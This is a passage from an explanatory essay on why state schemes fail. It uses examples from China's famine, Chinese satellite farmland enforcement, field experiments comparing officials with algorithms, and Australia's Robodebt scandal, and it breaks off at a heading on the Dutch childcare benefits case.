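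The pupils did absorb the political part of the curriculum. Carlitz and colleagues compared people who were of primary-school age during the campaign with people slightly older or younger, across districts where officials had moved more or fewer families. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of people living in villages raised the school-age group's identification with Tanzania, rather than their own ethnic group, by 0.23 standard deviations. Men in this group were also about 6 percentage points more likely to marry someone from another ethnic group. Living in a village seems to have had little effect on identity by itself, and the researchers credit the political education that children received there.

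This is an achievement in a country with so many ethnic groups, especially as forced villages in Ethiopia and Mozambique preceded long conflicts. But the same pupils grew up to demand less democratic accountability and to approve more of one-party rule. Osafo-Kwaako, however, found less support for one-party rule in heavily villagized districts. Both results can be right because Osafo-Kwaako left out the age group that had received political education inside the villages. Citizens who object less are less likely to tell the government when a plan is failing, so this kind of success may have made later mistakes harder to correct.

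### A grain quota fixed too early

China's famine of 1959 to 1961 killed between 16.5 and 45 million people in the countryside. It followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to industrialize and to merge farms into giant communes. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) finds that the countryside kept enough food on average to avoid a severe famine if people had shared it evenly, so a failed harvest alone does not explain the deaths. The paper also finds that regions that produced more food per person had higher death rates, but only in the famine years.

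Meng and colleagues attribute the pattern to how the state collected grain. Officials set each region's quota from the harvest they expected, took a larger share from more productive regions, and could not adjust the quota when the actual harvest came in. Suppose a plan expects a harvest of $E$ kilograms per person and intends to leave each villager with $R$. The quota is then $E - R$. If the actual harvest is only $H$, the food left in the village is

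$$H - (E - R) = R - (E - H)$$

The state gets its full quota, and the villagers bear the entire forecasting error.

In a hypothetical example, two districts have equal populations, and each person needs 200 kilograms of grain a year. Planners intend to leave everyone 220. They forecast harvests of 400 kilograms per person in the rich district and 250 in the poor one, so they set quotas of 180 and 30 kilograms per person. Both harvests then come in 20% below the forecast.

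| | Rich district | Poor district |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest per person (kg) | 400 | 250 |
| Quota | 180 | 30 |
| Actual harvest | 320 | 200 |
| Left after the quota | 140 | 170 |

The rich district grew 60% more food than the poor one but ended up with less. Both were short of food, although the two harvests averaged 260 kilograms per person, well above what people need. If officials had cut the quotas after the harvest to 120 kilograms per person in the rich district and zero in the poor one, everyone would have kept 200 kilograms and the state would still have collected more than half of what it planned.

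Everyone in this example reports honestly, but in practice many local officials inflated their figures, which made things worse. If officials in the rich district had claimed 500 kilograms, the quota would have been 280 and the villagers would have kept 40.

In an early draft, Meng, Qian and Yared (2010) estimated that food production in 1959 was 13% lower than the year before but still almost three times what was needed to prevent deaths from famine. The multiple depends on how much food a person needs to survive, and a national surplus does not mean that every village had enough grain. The study also can't rule out that politics strengthened the regional pattern. For example, leaders of grain-rich provinces may have been more eager to impress Beijing and have taken more than the rules required. Even so, a harvest failure alone would not produce higher death rates where there was more food.

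The famine fits the last of the six steps, in which errors go uncorrected, better than it fits Scott's argument about practical farming skill. Villagers did not need farming skill to know that the granary was empty. They could not keep the grain, and officials who knew the truth had good reason to fear reporting it.

Better measurement would also have helped. If the forecast in the example had been 5% too high rather than 20%, the rich district would have kept 200 kilograms per person and the poor one 207.5, and nobody would have gone hungry. Here the problem was too little legibility, because the Chinese state's harvest records were badly wrong. Accurate crop estimates reduce this danger, provided the government lets them change the quota.

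### The campaign against sparrows

In 1958 the Chinese government also told people to exterminate sparrows, along with other pests, because sparrows eat grain. But sparrows also eat insects, and scientists warned that they were keeping crop pests down. *Campaigning for Extinction* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates the harm caused by ignoring this warning.

No one kept good records of how many sparrows lived in each county, so Frank and colleagues used an ecological model to predict how suitable each county was for sparrows. They then compared harvests in more and less suitable counties before and after the sparrow killing. For each standard deviation increase in suitability, rice production fell by a further 5.3% and wheat by a further 8.7%. They estimate that mortality was 9.6% higher in highly suitable counties, which implies nearly two million excess deaths, or about 4% to 12%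 of the famine's total, depending on the estimate used for the total.

Fixed quotas made these losses deadlier. In the rich district of the earlier example, a 5% shortfall is 20 kilograms per person. All of it comes out of the villagers' 220 kilograms, so their food falls by 9%. Frank and colleagues also find that state procurement worsened the effect.

The study's main weakness is that it uses a county's suitability for sparrows as a stand-in for the number killed there. Sparrows like farmland, and counties full of farmland may have suffered more from the Great Leap Forward for other reasons. The government later reversed the policy and, according to reports cited in a Cato Institute brief on the study, imported 250,000 sparrows from the Soviet Union. Rice and wheat yields had returned to their original levels by 1965. This recovery supports the researchers' explanation but is only suggestive,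 because other policies also changed in those years. Counties suited to sparrows also continued to produce more sweet potatoes, which may mean that farmers there had turned to a fallback crop and kept it.

The sparrow campaign had an incomplete objective because its planners counted the grain in a sparrow's stomach but not the insects. A VoxDev article on the research says the campaign's logic was not irrational on its face. Trained scientists knew the missing fact and said so, so it was not local knowledge that only a peasant could have had. Scott's explanation stresses planners who trust science too much, whereas the political leaders in this case did not trust it enough.

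### Satellites and China's farmland target

China's government still worries about running out of food, but its main safeguard is now a farmland target rather than a grain quota. *Balancing farmland protection, development* (Xu, 2025) describes a "red line" of 120 million hectares that must remain farmland, or about 860 square meters for each of China's 1.4 billion people. The target limits the loss of farmland to construction, which is a real danger because local governments and developers can earn far more from buildings than from wheat. But hectares are a rough proxy for food, because steep, stony land counts as much as a river plain.

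In September 2020 China's State Council ordered local governments to stop the non-agricultural use of farmland. It complained that officials had planted trees on protected fields, dug ornamental lakes, and laid out oversized green belts along roads and railways. Later rules also covered crops. In a guide for residents, the Yueyang city government explains that ordinary farmland is mainly for grain, oil crops, vegetables and similar produce, and that the best-protected land is mainly for grain. It twice adds that "mainly" does not mean "only", presumably because some people had been reading it that way.

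Satellites make such rules much easier to enforce. Under the national plan for the 2023 land survey, *2023年度全国国土变更调查实施方案*, the natural resources ministry compares new images of the whole country with the previous year's land database. It marks each patch that no longer looks like its recorded category and sends the list to local governments. County staff check the patches on the ground, and higher levels of government review the results. Farmers can't hide an orchard from a yearly survey the way many in Punjab hide straw fires, by lighting them after a satellite has passed over.

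A satellite image can show that a field has become an orchard, but not whether the change was lawful. Under the ministry's 2023 rules for judging flagged sites, that depends on paperwork, such as whether officials approved construction before it began. To catch mistakes in the map, the ministry also checks whether a site was wrongly designated as permanent farmland if officials had approved a building there first.

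Trees are even harder to classify. A joint notice from the ministry and the national forestry administration requires every parcel to have exactly one land category, which doesn't suit plots where farmers grow vegetables between fruit trees. The notice also treats similar-looking trees differently depending on their history. Trees planted under the state's program for turning fields back into forest can count as forest, but those a farmer planted independently on contracted farmland fall under the rules protecting farmland. Even an image classifier that identified every tree correctly could therefore not determine which ones were allowed to stay.

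### What AI does in the system

AI can speed up the comparison of images with records. In *Automated remote sensing monitoring of cropland non-agricultural and non-grain conversion*, Zhang, Yang and Dai (2026) present a method for detecting individual parcels of farmland converted to buildings or to crops other than grain. This is a research method, and the ministry may not use it. Yang (2025) describes a local system in the southern city of Maoming that combines satellite monitoring, digital maps and large datasets. Responsibility for flagged land passes from the city to the county, then to the township and the village.

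It is unclear how much of the national comparison the ministry has automated, but the procedure would work in much the same way whether a person or a learned model marked the changes. Someone still has to decide what to do about a marked orchard. A model mainly reduces the work of finding it, so officials can look for smaller changes more often. As a result, village officials more often have to choose between explaining a mismatch and removing it. If explaining takes three visits and a file of documents, while clearing the trees with a hired bulldozer takes an afternoon, some officials will clear them even when the rules would have let the trees stay.

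### Cleared orchards and a partial correction

In the spring of 2023, reports spread that local governments were doing roughly this. Radio Free Asia's *China is bulldozing parks and “green belt” around Chengdu* describes how parks and gardens that the city had spent years and billions of dollars creating were destroyed. The plan was to replace them with 100,000 *mu* of farmland. The article converts this to about 40,000 hectares, but a hectare is 15 *mu*, so the correct figure is about 6,700.

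Annie Lab's *China's about-face on forest conservation policy breeds a tirade of misinformation* (2023) finds many false or misleading stories on Chinese social media, but confirms that officials in Sichuan and Henan had introduced controversial measures. It also notes that the previous October, the central government had suspended its 1999 forest restoration program. Some of the pressure on trees therefore came from a deliberate policy change that would have happened without satellites.

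The ministry responded on 14 June 2023 by banning local departments from forcibly uprooting fruit trees or filling in fishponds during the peak growing and harvest seasons, according to Li (2023) in *Ministry bans behaviors that reduce country's arable land*. In its notice, the ministry criticized the one-size-fits-all methods officials used to get good data for their farmland reports, and warned against balancing the figures at the expense of the land's quality. This is close to an official admission that the proxy had started to work against its purpose. PotatoPro's *China bans 'one-size-fits-all' approach to farmland reclamation amid food security drive* says the order followed a series of complaints. It describes a general ban on bulldozing orchards, nurseries and ponds, but under the ban Li describes, officials could still clear an orchard after the farmer had picked the fruit.

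Sometimes a rival agency caught the damage. 国家林业和草原局, the national forestry administration, published ten cases of people illegally destroying forest to create farmland, often under a rule that requires new fields to replace those lost to construction. The first was a land project in Shanxi province that took 95 hectares inside a nature reserve. A forest inspection discovered it in 2020, and the authorities later restored the vegetation and disciplined five people. The forestry administration has its own maps and target, so it recorded a loss where the farmland accounts showed a gain, but a farmer with an orchard usually has no such agency to defend their interests.

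The central government has since loosened its methods but kept the target. Xu reports that in June 2025 the ministry insisted that nobody may breach the red line, but asked officials to balance it with farmers' interests and rural industry. The 2026 survey plan, *2026年度一体化调查监测实施方案* (2026), provides for nationwide satellite monitoring every quarter, describes the results as a source of risk warnings, and directs localities to adapt the survey's indicators to their own conditions. At least one region has told its officials not to order farmland restored on the basis of the satellite flags for its annual survey.

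These instructions came far sooner than any correction in the German forests, probably because a bulldozed orchard is visible at once and its owner can complain. It is much harder to tell whether they changed what village officials do. Someone would have to visit a random sample of the recovered parcels, find out what grew there before, and check whether anyone has harvested a crop there since. A count of recovered hectares isn't enough, because it rises whether an official reclaims an abandoned field or uproots a healthy orchard.

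## Field experiments on the value of local knowledge

The value of local knowledge is hard to measure from historical cases because planners who ignored it usually changed many other things at the same time. Tanzanian villagers were moved off the soil they knew, but they also lived through a drought and had to farm communally. Economists have since tested the value of local knowledge more directly by letting officials or residents decide some cases, applying a rule or a statistical model to others, and comparing the results.

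Knowing something that the record omits isn't enough to beat a rule. Suppose a rule gets 80% of yes-or-no decisions right, and an official may reverse any of them. An official who reverses ten at random will, on average, spoil eight right decisions and correct two. To break even, the official has to pick out cases in which the rule is wrong half the time, which is two and a half times its usual error rate. (This treats both kinds of mistake as equally costly.)

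### Ranking the poor in Indonesia

*Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment conducted with Indonesia's government in 640 neighborhoods averaging 54 households each. The poorest households in each neighborhood would get a single payment of about $3, a little more than a day's wage. Most poor Indonesians have no verifiable record of their earnings, so the researchers tested three ways of choosing recipients, randomly assigning one to each neighborhood.

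In the first group, government surveyors went door to door and recorded 49 indicators, such as the material of the walls, whether the family had a motorbike, and the education of the household head. A formula that differed by district then used these indicators to predict the household's consumption per person, a method economists call a proxy means test. On average, the formulas explained 48% of the variation in consumption.

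In the second group, residents met and ranked every household from poorest to richest. A facilitator hung a string across the room, held up two name cards and asked which household was better off, then added the other cards in order, one by one. The third group used a hybrid, in which residents made the ranking and surveyors applied the formula to the households ranked poorest.

An independent company had already surveyed a sample of households about their consumption, so the researchers could count each method's mistakes. Against a poverty line of about $2 per person per day, the formula misclassified 30% of all households, including 52% of the poor ones. Community ranking and the hybrid each had overall error rates about 3 percentage points higher, a marginally significant difference. Most of the extra mistakes involved households near the line, and residents identified the very poorest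 about as well as the formula did. Simulated payments of about $10 a month lowered the poverty rate from 33.9% to 31.5% with the formula and to 32.0% with either alternative.

Residents much preferred their own ranking. Comment boxes collected an average of 1.7 complaints in formula neighborhoods and 0.6 where residents had decided. About 94% of neighborhood heads thought community ranking was appropriate, compared with 57% for the formula. Community ranking was also cheaper, at $110 per village including the value of residents' time, against $153 for the formula. The hybrid cost the most and was no more accurate than community ranking alone.

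Fatigue seems to have contributed more to the residents' additional mistakes than local leaders steering money to their relatives. The meetings lasted 1.7 hours on average. The facilitators took the cards in random order, and residents ranked the first few households more accurately than those in the second half of the meeting. To test for favoritism, the researchers limited half of the meetings to a few people chosen by the neighborhood head, and the error rate stayed the same. Leaders and their relatives were also about 7 percentage points less likely to receive the payment under community ranking than under the formula.

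But the main reason was that residents had a different idea of poverty. They ranked widows as poorer than other people with the same consumption, and large families as better off, perhaps because a large household can share some of its costs. Their lists matched measured consumption less closely than the formula's did, but were closer to how households rated their own position. Residents also knew things the surveyors had not recorded, since their rankings still correlated with neighbors' consumption after the researchers accounted for everything in the formula.

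Some of the residents' "errors" were therefore disagreements with the government about whom to help. A better formula for predicting consumption would not settle whether a widow who is getting by this month should count as poor.

The payment was small and made only once, so leaders had little reason to interfere. They might behave differently if they controlled a monthly benefit. *Targeting the poor*, a second study by Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, covered 600 villages and found that community targeting did less well. It also found that self-targeting, which requires people to apply, reached poorer people than the formula did, at a lower administrative cost.

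### Choosing which factories to inspect in Gujarat

Pollution officials in the Indian state of Gujarat normally decide for themselves which factories to inspect. They can concentrate on the worst polluters, but they could also spare a friend or harass a factory until it pays a bribe. J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* summarizes an experiment on 960 plants that tested what happens when officials lose some of this choice. The researchers doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants, with the extra inspections assigned at random.

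The extra inspections increased compliance only slightly. They found fewer extreme polluters than the inspections the regulator chose itself. In a 2014 version of the study, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues estimated that the average inspection in the treatment group cost plants only about half as much as one in the control group. In the final version (2018), they used a model of the regulator's behavior to separate the effect of more inspections from the effect of assigning them at random. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest could get ten visits. In the model's simulations, inspections that the regulator assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

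Duflo and colleagues also conclude that the regulator had poor information about which plants were polluting. The two findings are compatible. Suppose 10 of 100 plants are extreme polluters and the regulator has time to inspect 10 plants. Random inspections would find one extreme polluter on average. An official who chose which plants to inspect and found three would do three times as well as random selection, but would still miss the other seven.

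Random selection is also a very weak benchmark because it uses no information, whereas a statistical model could use past pollution readings, the type of factory and its history of violations. The regulator presumably used some of the same records, so its advantage can't all have come from unwritten knowledge. The experiment is good evidence against removing officials' discretion without replacing it, but it doesn't show that officials would have chosen better than a competent model.

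### Two tax experiments in Senegal

Senegal has tested officials against algorithms in two areas of taxation, with opposite results. In the first experiment, tax inspectors chose half of the year's audits and a risk-scoring formula chose the other half. Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2025) report in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* that the formula's audits detected 47% less evasion and did not reduce corruption. Another version of the paper puts the shortfall at 89%, so its direction is much more certain than its size. Inspectors were also 17 percentage points less likely to carry out audits the formula had chosen, which may explain part of the difference.

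The second experiment took place during a property census in Dakar, Senegal, between 2021 and 2023. Senegal taxes the rent a property could earn, but few reliable records of rents exist, so officials traditionally visit a building and estimate its rent. In *Discretion versus algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) randomly divided 94 small neighborhoods, with more than 41,600 properties, into two groups. Officials used their own judgment in one group, while an algorithm in the other combined satellite images with features that officials recorded on a tablet. The researchers also tested a simpler algorithm that used only a building's location and built area.

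The researchers compared the officials' valuations and those of two algorithms with certified assessors' valuations of 2,289 properties. The average gap from the assessors' values was 45% smaller for the first algorithm than for the officials, and 56% smaller for the simpler algorithm. The simpler algorithm did better because officials had entered some building features incorrectly.

Officials particularly undervalued expensive homes. Under the tax code, owners of the most valuable fifth of properties should have paid 8.6% of rental value, but with the officials' valuations they would have paid 1.7%, less than half the rate for the cheapest fifth. To test whether bribery explained this, the researchers showed officials photographs of properties in a setting where they had nothing to gain. The officials still undervalued the expensive ones, which suggests that they didn't know what such homes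 were worth.

Officials kept some advantage on the cheapest fifth of properties, which they were less likely than the algorithm to overvalue. They did relatively well when they had met the owner or the property was rented. Knebelmann and colleagues suggest letting officials value these properties and using the simpler algorithm for the rest.

The researchers also explain why the two Senegalese experiments came out differently. The tax inspectors were highly skilled, and the audit formula was based on international practice rather than records of who had actually evaded tax. The property algorithm, by contrast, was trained on 4,916 valuations by professional assessors, so it in effect applied the judgment of people who knew the market to a whole city. The Dakar result is therefore strong evidence that sending an official to look at a building doesn't guarantee much knowledge of it, but weak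 evidence against human expertise in general.

The assessors' valuations were also the benchmark, which could favor an algorithm trained to reproduce them. The researchers tested it on properties outside its training data and also retrained it on values from their own surveys. It became less accurate but still outperformed the officials.

### American judges and a risk score

After an arrest in the United States, a judge often decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 such decisions by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. An algorithm scored each defendant on factors such as age, criminal record and current charges, then recommended release or detention. Judges could override the recommendation for any reason, and did so in 18% of cases.

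By law, the judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again. This makes the comparison cleaner than in Indonesia, where residents and the government wanted different things. But no one can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if free. If a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, the fair comparison is with the 80 the algorithm scores as safest, but the judge will have jailed some of them.

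Angelova and colleagues get around this by using the court's rotating shifts, which assign defendants to judges more or less at random. Some judges release almost everyone below a given risk score. The researchers plot each judge's release rate for such defendants against the misconduct rate of those released. They then extend the trend to a release rate of 100%, which estimates how the whole group would behave if free. For each judge $j$, they calculate

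$$\Delta_j = M_j - A_j$$

$M_j$ is the misconduct rate among the defendants the judge released, and $A_j$ is the estimated rate if the algorithm had released the same share. The difference $M_j - A_j$ is zero for a judge who ranks defendants in the same order as the algorithm, even if the judge is more lenient. A positive difference means that the judge ranked defendants less accurately than the algorithm did.

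Judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. An estimated 69% did worse than they would have by releasing people at random, though this figure has a standard error of 14 percentage points.

Judges in these hearings had little chance to use local knowledge. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant nothing. They also got little feedback, because a defendant who was arrested again usually appeared before a different judge. Years on the job did not predict which judges did well. Unlike Scott's harbor pilot, who learns when a ship runs aground, these judges rarely saw the results of their decisions and could repeat the same mistake for decades.

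### How the researchers infer private information

The researchers could not directly observe what the better judges knew, so they inferred it by elimination. They first checked whether these judges made better use of the recorded facts. Among defendants with similar risk scores, the better and worse judges gave much the same weight to criminal record, charges and the other facts the algorithm used.

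Angelova and colleagues then trained a model to predict the decisions of the better and worse judges from the recorded facts alone, and estimated what the misconduct rate would have been if the judges had always acted as predicted. The estimated rates for the two groups were nearly identical. But the better judges' actual decisions had better results than their predicted ones, and the worse judges' had worse results. The recorded facts can't explain this difference, so Angelova and colleagues attribute it to how judges used private information, meaning anything available to the judge but not to the algorithm.

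For example, two defendants may have identical records, but only one has a place in a drug treatment program. The model has to treat them alike. A judge who releases only the one with the treatment place may do better than the model, but a judge who decides based on their accents will probably do worse.

Other evidence suggests what the information was. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. They were also 9 percentage points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions on release. The worse judges were less willing to release people without a telephone number or with an out-of-state address, although neither fact helped much in predicting risk.

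The researchers sorted judges by their results, which weakens the inference, because a group selected for good results is likely to beat a prediction that performed much like the algorithm. The "high-skill" group was also loosely defined. It included every judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so some of its members probably did do worse. But luck can't explain all the results, because differences between judges persisted. If one judge's predicted misconduct rate, relative to the algorithm, was one percentage point higher than another's in the first half of the data, it was about 0.7 points higher in the second half.

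### Bias and outside pressure

Discretion also lets officials act on considerations that should not influence them. In the bail survey, the worse judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race than the better judges did. They were also 5.6 percentage points less likely to release people in the shifts after a hearing for an unrelated defendant who had been free before trial and now faced a serious violent charge. The better judges showed no clear reaction. In Dakar, officials valued the same photographed property 31% lower if the researchers described the owner as retired, although retirees there didn't have cheaper homes or lower incomes. Lower valuations of this kind give retirees a tax cut that nobody voted for.

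Elections can affect discretion too. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges seeking reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They then returned to normal, and misconduct rates hardly changed.

Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compares cases in which bail judges received an algorithmic recommendation with cases in which they did not. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40%. Albright thinks recommendations change the consequences a judge faces for a decision, perhaps because a judge who follows one can share the blame if things go wrong. Officials who can formally override a recommendation may therefore do so less often than their own knowledge would justify.

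The algorithm is not always the fairer choice. The bail judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to produce smaller racial disparities. The value of local knowledge depends heavily on the task and the person, and neither job title nor length of service is a reliable sign of it. Scott was right that some people on the spot know important things that the record leaves out. But giving everyone in an office discretion in order to benefit from the few who use it well can make decisions worse overall.

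### Skill loss among doctors who use AI

These experiments measure what people know at one moment. If officials stop practicing a skill because a machine does most of the work, they may lose the knowledge that would let them correct the machine. The best-known recent evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that in late 2021 introduced an AI system for spotting bowel polyps. The clinics then used the AI on some days and switched it off on others.

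The researchers compared only colonoscopies performed without AI, from the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients after it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational and had no comparison group of clinics that never adopted AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After the researchers adjusted for both, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. Workload is harder to rule out, because the clinics' eligible examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second,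 and the doctors may have been more rushed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the clinical AI researcher Venet Osmani similarly warned against concluding that AI alone had caused a loss of skill.

Three months is also a short time for someone with decades of practice to forget how to recognize a polyp. The doctors may instead have become used to the machine marking polyps and searched less carefully without it. Doctors could probably recover much faster from a lapse in attention than from a loss of skill, though either would harm patients just as much while it lasted. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, but these were too rare for the comparison to be very informative.

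A commentary titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, however, describes a study by Okumura and colleagues as a reassuring signal that doctors can learn from such systems. Budzyń and colleagues also cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points while it was in use. Weaker unaided skills may be acceptable if the AI is always available and keeps working well, but they matter more if doctors are supposed to catch its mistakes.

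Officials who process benefits or set taxes might lose skills in the same way, but results from colonoscopies are a poor guide to how quickly that would happen. The clinics could measure the change only because they sometimes switched the AI off. An agency that runs every case through an AI system would have no unaided decisions to examine, and might not discover that its staff had lost the skill until the system failed.

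## Why errors went uncorrected in automated welfare systems

In the two best-known scandals in automated welfare, Australia's Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair, government lawyers, tribunal members and affected families pointed out errors, but the agencies carried on for years. This differs from the problem of doctors who rely on a machine and may stop noticing its mistakes.

Both countries are democracies, so neither meets Scott's last two conditions, an authoritarian state and a weak civil society, and neither scheme caused anything like the Chinese famine. But Scott's argument implies that democratic institutions should stop a bad scheme before it does great harm. They eventually stopped both schemes, but the delay needs explaining.

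### How averaging produced false debts

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and their benefit falls as their earnings rise. Some people report too little, by mistake or on purpose. To find them, the Department of Human Services compared these reports with tax-office records, which cover a whole year.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, describes the procedure. The department divided a person's yearly income by 26 and treated the result as their income for each fortnight. If that was more than the person had reported for a fortnight on benefits, the department inferred that they had under-reported, invited them to prove otherwise, and billed them if they couldn't.

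Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the next 13 on benefits, correctly reporting no income. The tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person seems to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. If the full benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, an income of A$1,000 would reduce it by A$450. The department would therefore demand A$5,850 for the 13 fortnights from someone who owes nothing.

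Averaging gives the right answer for people whose pay never changes. For others, it can also hide a real overpayment. If the same worker had claimed benefits during the 13 working fortnights and reported earning A$1,000 a fortnight instead of A$2,000, the average would have matched the false reports.

The missing fact was hardly local knowledge in Scott's sense, since the department already had a fortnightly earnings figure from each recipient. It chose to trust a coarser record instead. It had some reason to, because people can misreport their earnings. But a mismatch between the two records shows only that either the reports were wrong or the pay was uneven. Justice Murphy of the Federal Court wrote in a 2021 judgment, quoted by the National Anti-Corruption Commission, that it should have been obvious to senior officials and ministers that many recipients have casual or intermittent work.

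### Who had to find the payslips

Because the records could not settle the question, the result depended on who had to produce more evidence. Robodebt required the recipient to produce it. The department pursued debts going back to the 2010–11 tax year, so in 2016 someone might have needed payslips from a café that had closed five years earlier. The department could not distinguish people who were too ill to answer the letter, or never received it, from people who had no defense.

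Staff could mark a vulnerable person's file, but the mark could expire automatically. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended removing this automatic expiry. The Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

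Before Robodebt, staff who checked cases by hand had averaged people's income as a last resort. At least two officials who worked on the new scheme honestly believed that nothing had changed in principle. But a caseworker who averages one person's income after other inquiries fail is likely to do much less harm than a computer that averages the income of everyone who doesn't send in proof.

Officials also used the average as evidence of fault. In a passage that Self-Employed Australia reproduces, the Royal Commission describes internal legal advice that assumed any recipient with a debt produced by averaging must have failed to report a change in income, which could justify a penalty. The Commission calls this "an extraordinary assumption".

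### The legal advice that Cabinet did not see

The law required assessments to be based on what people had actually earned. In November 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers advised the Department of Social Services, which oversaw welfare policy, that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. The advice could have ended the scheme or sent it to parliament for a change in the law.

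Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, told officials in the policy department that the scheme would not involve averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that he knew averaging would be central to it. The policy department dropped its objection, and a Cabinet committee approved the scheme in March 2015 as one of 51 proposals from the same portfolio. The committee met for four to six hours at a time over several weeks and worked mostly from summaries, rarely looking at the attachments. Even the full proposal didn't mention averaging or the legal problem.

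Officials' incentives all favored going ahead. An official who kept raising the legal problem would have delayed a promised saving, while the harm from keeping quiet fell on people outside the department. The Royal Commission's preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes public servants going to great lengths to "oblige ministers on a quest for savings". The anti-corruption investigation also identified more ordinary causes, including an unrealistic timetable, a manager who put unreasonable pressure on staff, and a compliance branch that knew very little social security law.

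Another chance came in January 2017, when press criticism led the department to pause the scheme and the Commonwealth Ombudsman began an investigation. The Ombudsman received the 2014 legal advice, but with a false explanation that it concerned a different proposal. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official in the policy department, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and the department resumed it. The investigation probably did more harm than good, because the department could cite it against critics.

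### Tribunal rulings that stayed private

People could also challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which began ruling against averaging in 2016. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, issued the first of five decisions explaining why Robodebt was unlawful. A ministerial transcript, the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, gives the number of such cases as 424.

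The tribunal's first tier made these rulings and did not publish them. If the department had appealed, the cases would have gone to the second tier and become public. Instead of appealing, the department dropped the individual debts and kept averaging everyone else's income. The Canberra Times reports that the Royal Commission found this had "shielded" the government from bad publicity. Even inside the department, the rulings did not circulate widely. The manager of its appeals branch told the Commission that she had not read a key ruling or the 2014 legal advice, and that nobody could read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year, according to The New Daily (2023).

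Carney later calculated that the tribunal had dealt with only 0.05% of the unlawful debts (University of Sydney, 2023). The department could therefore lose every case and still keep 99.95% of the money, less any debts corrected in other ways.

The small number of appeals is easy to understand. The scheme wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, an average of about A$1,970 each. Someone deciding purely on financial grounds would appeal only if

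$$pD > c$$

where $D$ is the debt, $p$ is the chance of winning as that person sees it, and $c$ is the cost of appealing, including time off work and stress. A person who puts the chance at 20% would expect to gain A$394 and would not appeal if it cost A$500. But someone who knew that the tribunal kept ruling against averaging might put the chance at 90%, which makes an appeal worth A$1,773. Keeping the rulings private probably prevented many of the appeals that would have overwhelmed the scheme.

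The victims were also isolated from one another. A test case costing A$1 million would have come to less than A$3 each if they had shared it, but none of them could organize that alone, and a government letter about a private debt gave them no way to find the others.

### The court case and compensation

Victoria Legal Aid helped solve this problem by backing one recipient, Deanna Amato, in a Federal Court challenge. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised the government that parts of the averaging process were unlawful. The government conceded Amato's case in November and announced that it would stop raising debts from averaged income alone. It later canceled existing debts and promised refunds. Federal Court orders are public, and the argument that defeated Amato's debt also applied to the other averaged debts.

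A change of government in 2022 led to the Royal Commission, which found that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commission's 57 recommendations included publishing important first-tier rulings and giving officials a legal duty to help the Ombudsman.

The evidence it uncovered also led to more compensation, on top of an earlier A$112 million settlement. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The scheme has now cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, over three times what it wrongly collected. OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill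 2026* (2026) records that parliament passed a bill on the payouts in September. The bill was meant to exempt them from tax and income tests, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Otherwise they could have counted as income and reduced some victims' benefits.

The scheme turned out very badly for the government, but not necessarily for the people who promised the savings in 2015. Withnell and Wilson have both retired. In March 2026, the anti-corruption investigation found that they had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It cleared the other four people, including former minister Scott Morrison, and concluded that there was too little admissible evidence to prosecute anyone.

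Haste, ignorance and reluctance to cause trouble are enough to explain most of what went wrong. But the two proven deceptions occurred when another department and the Ombudsman might have stopped the scheme.

### How a small gap became a large Dutch debt

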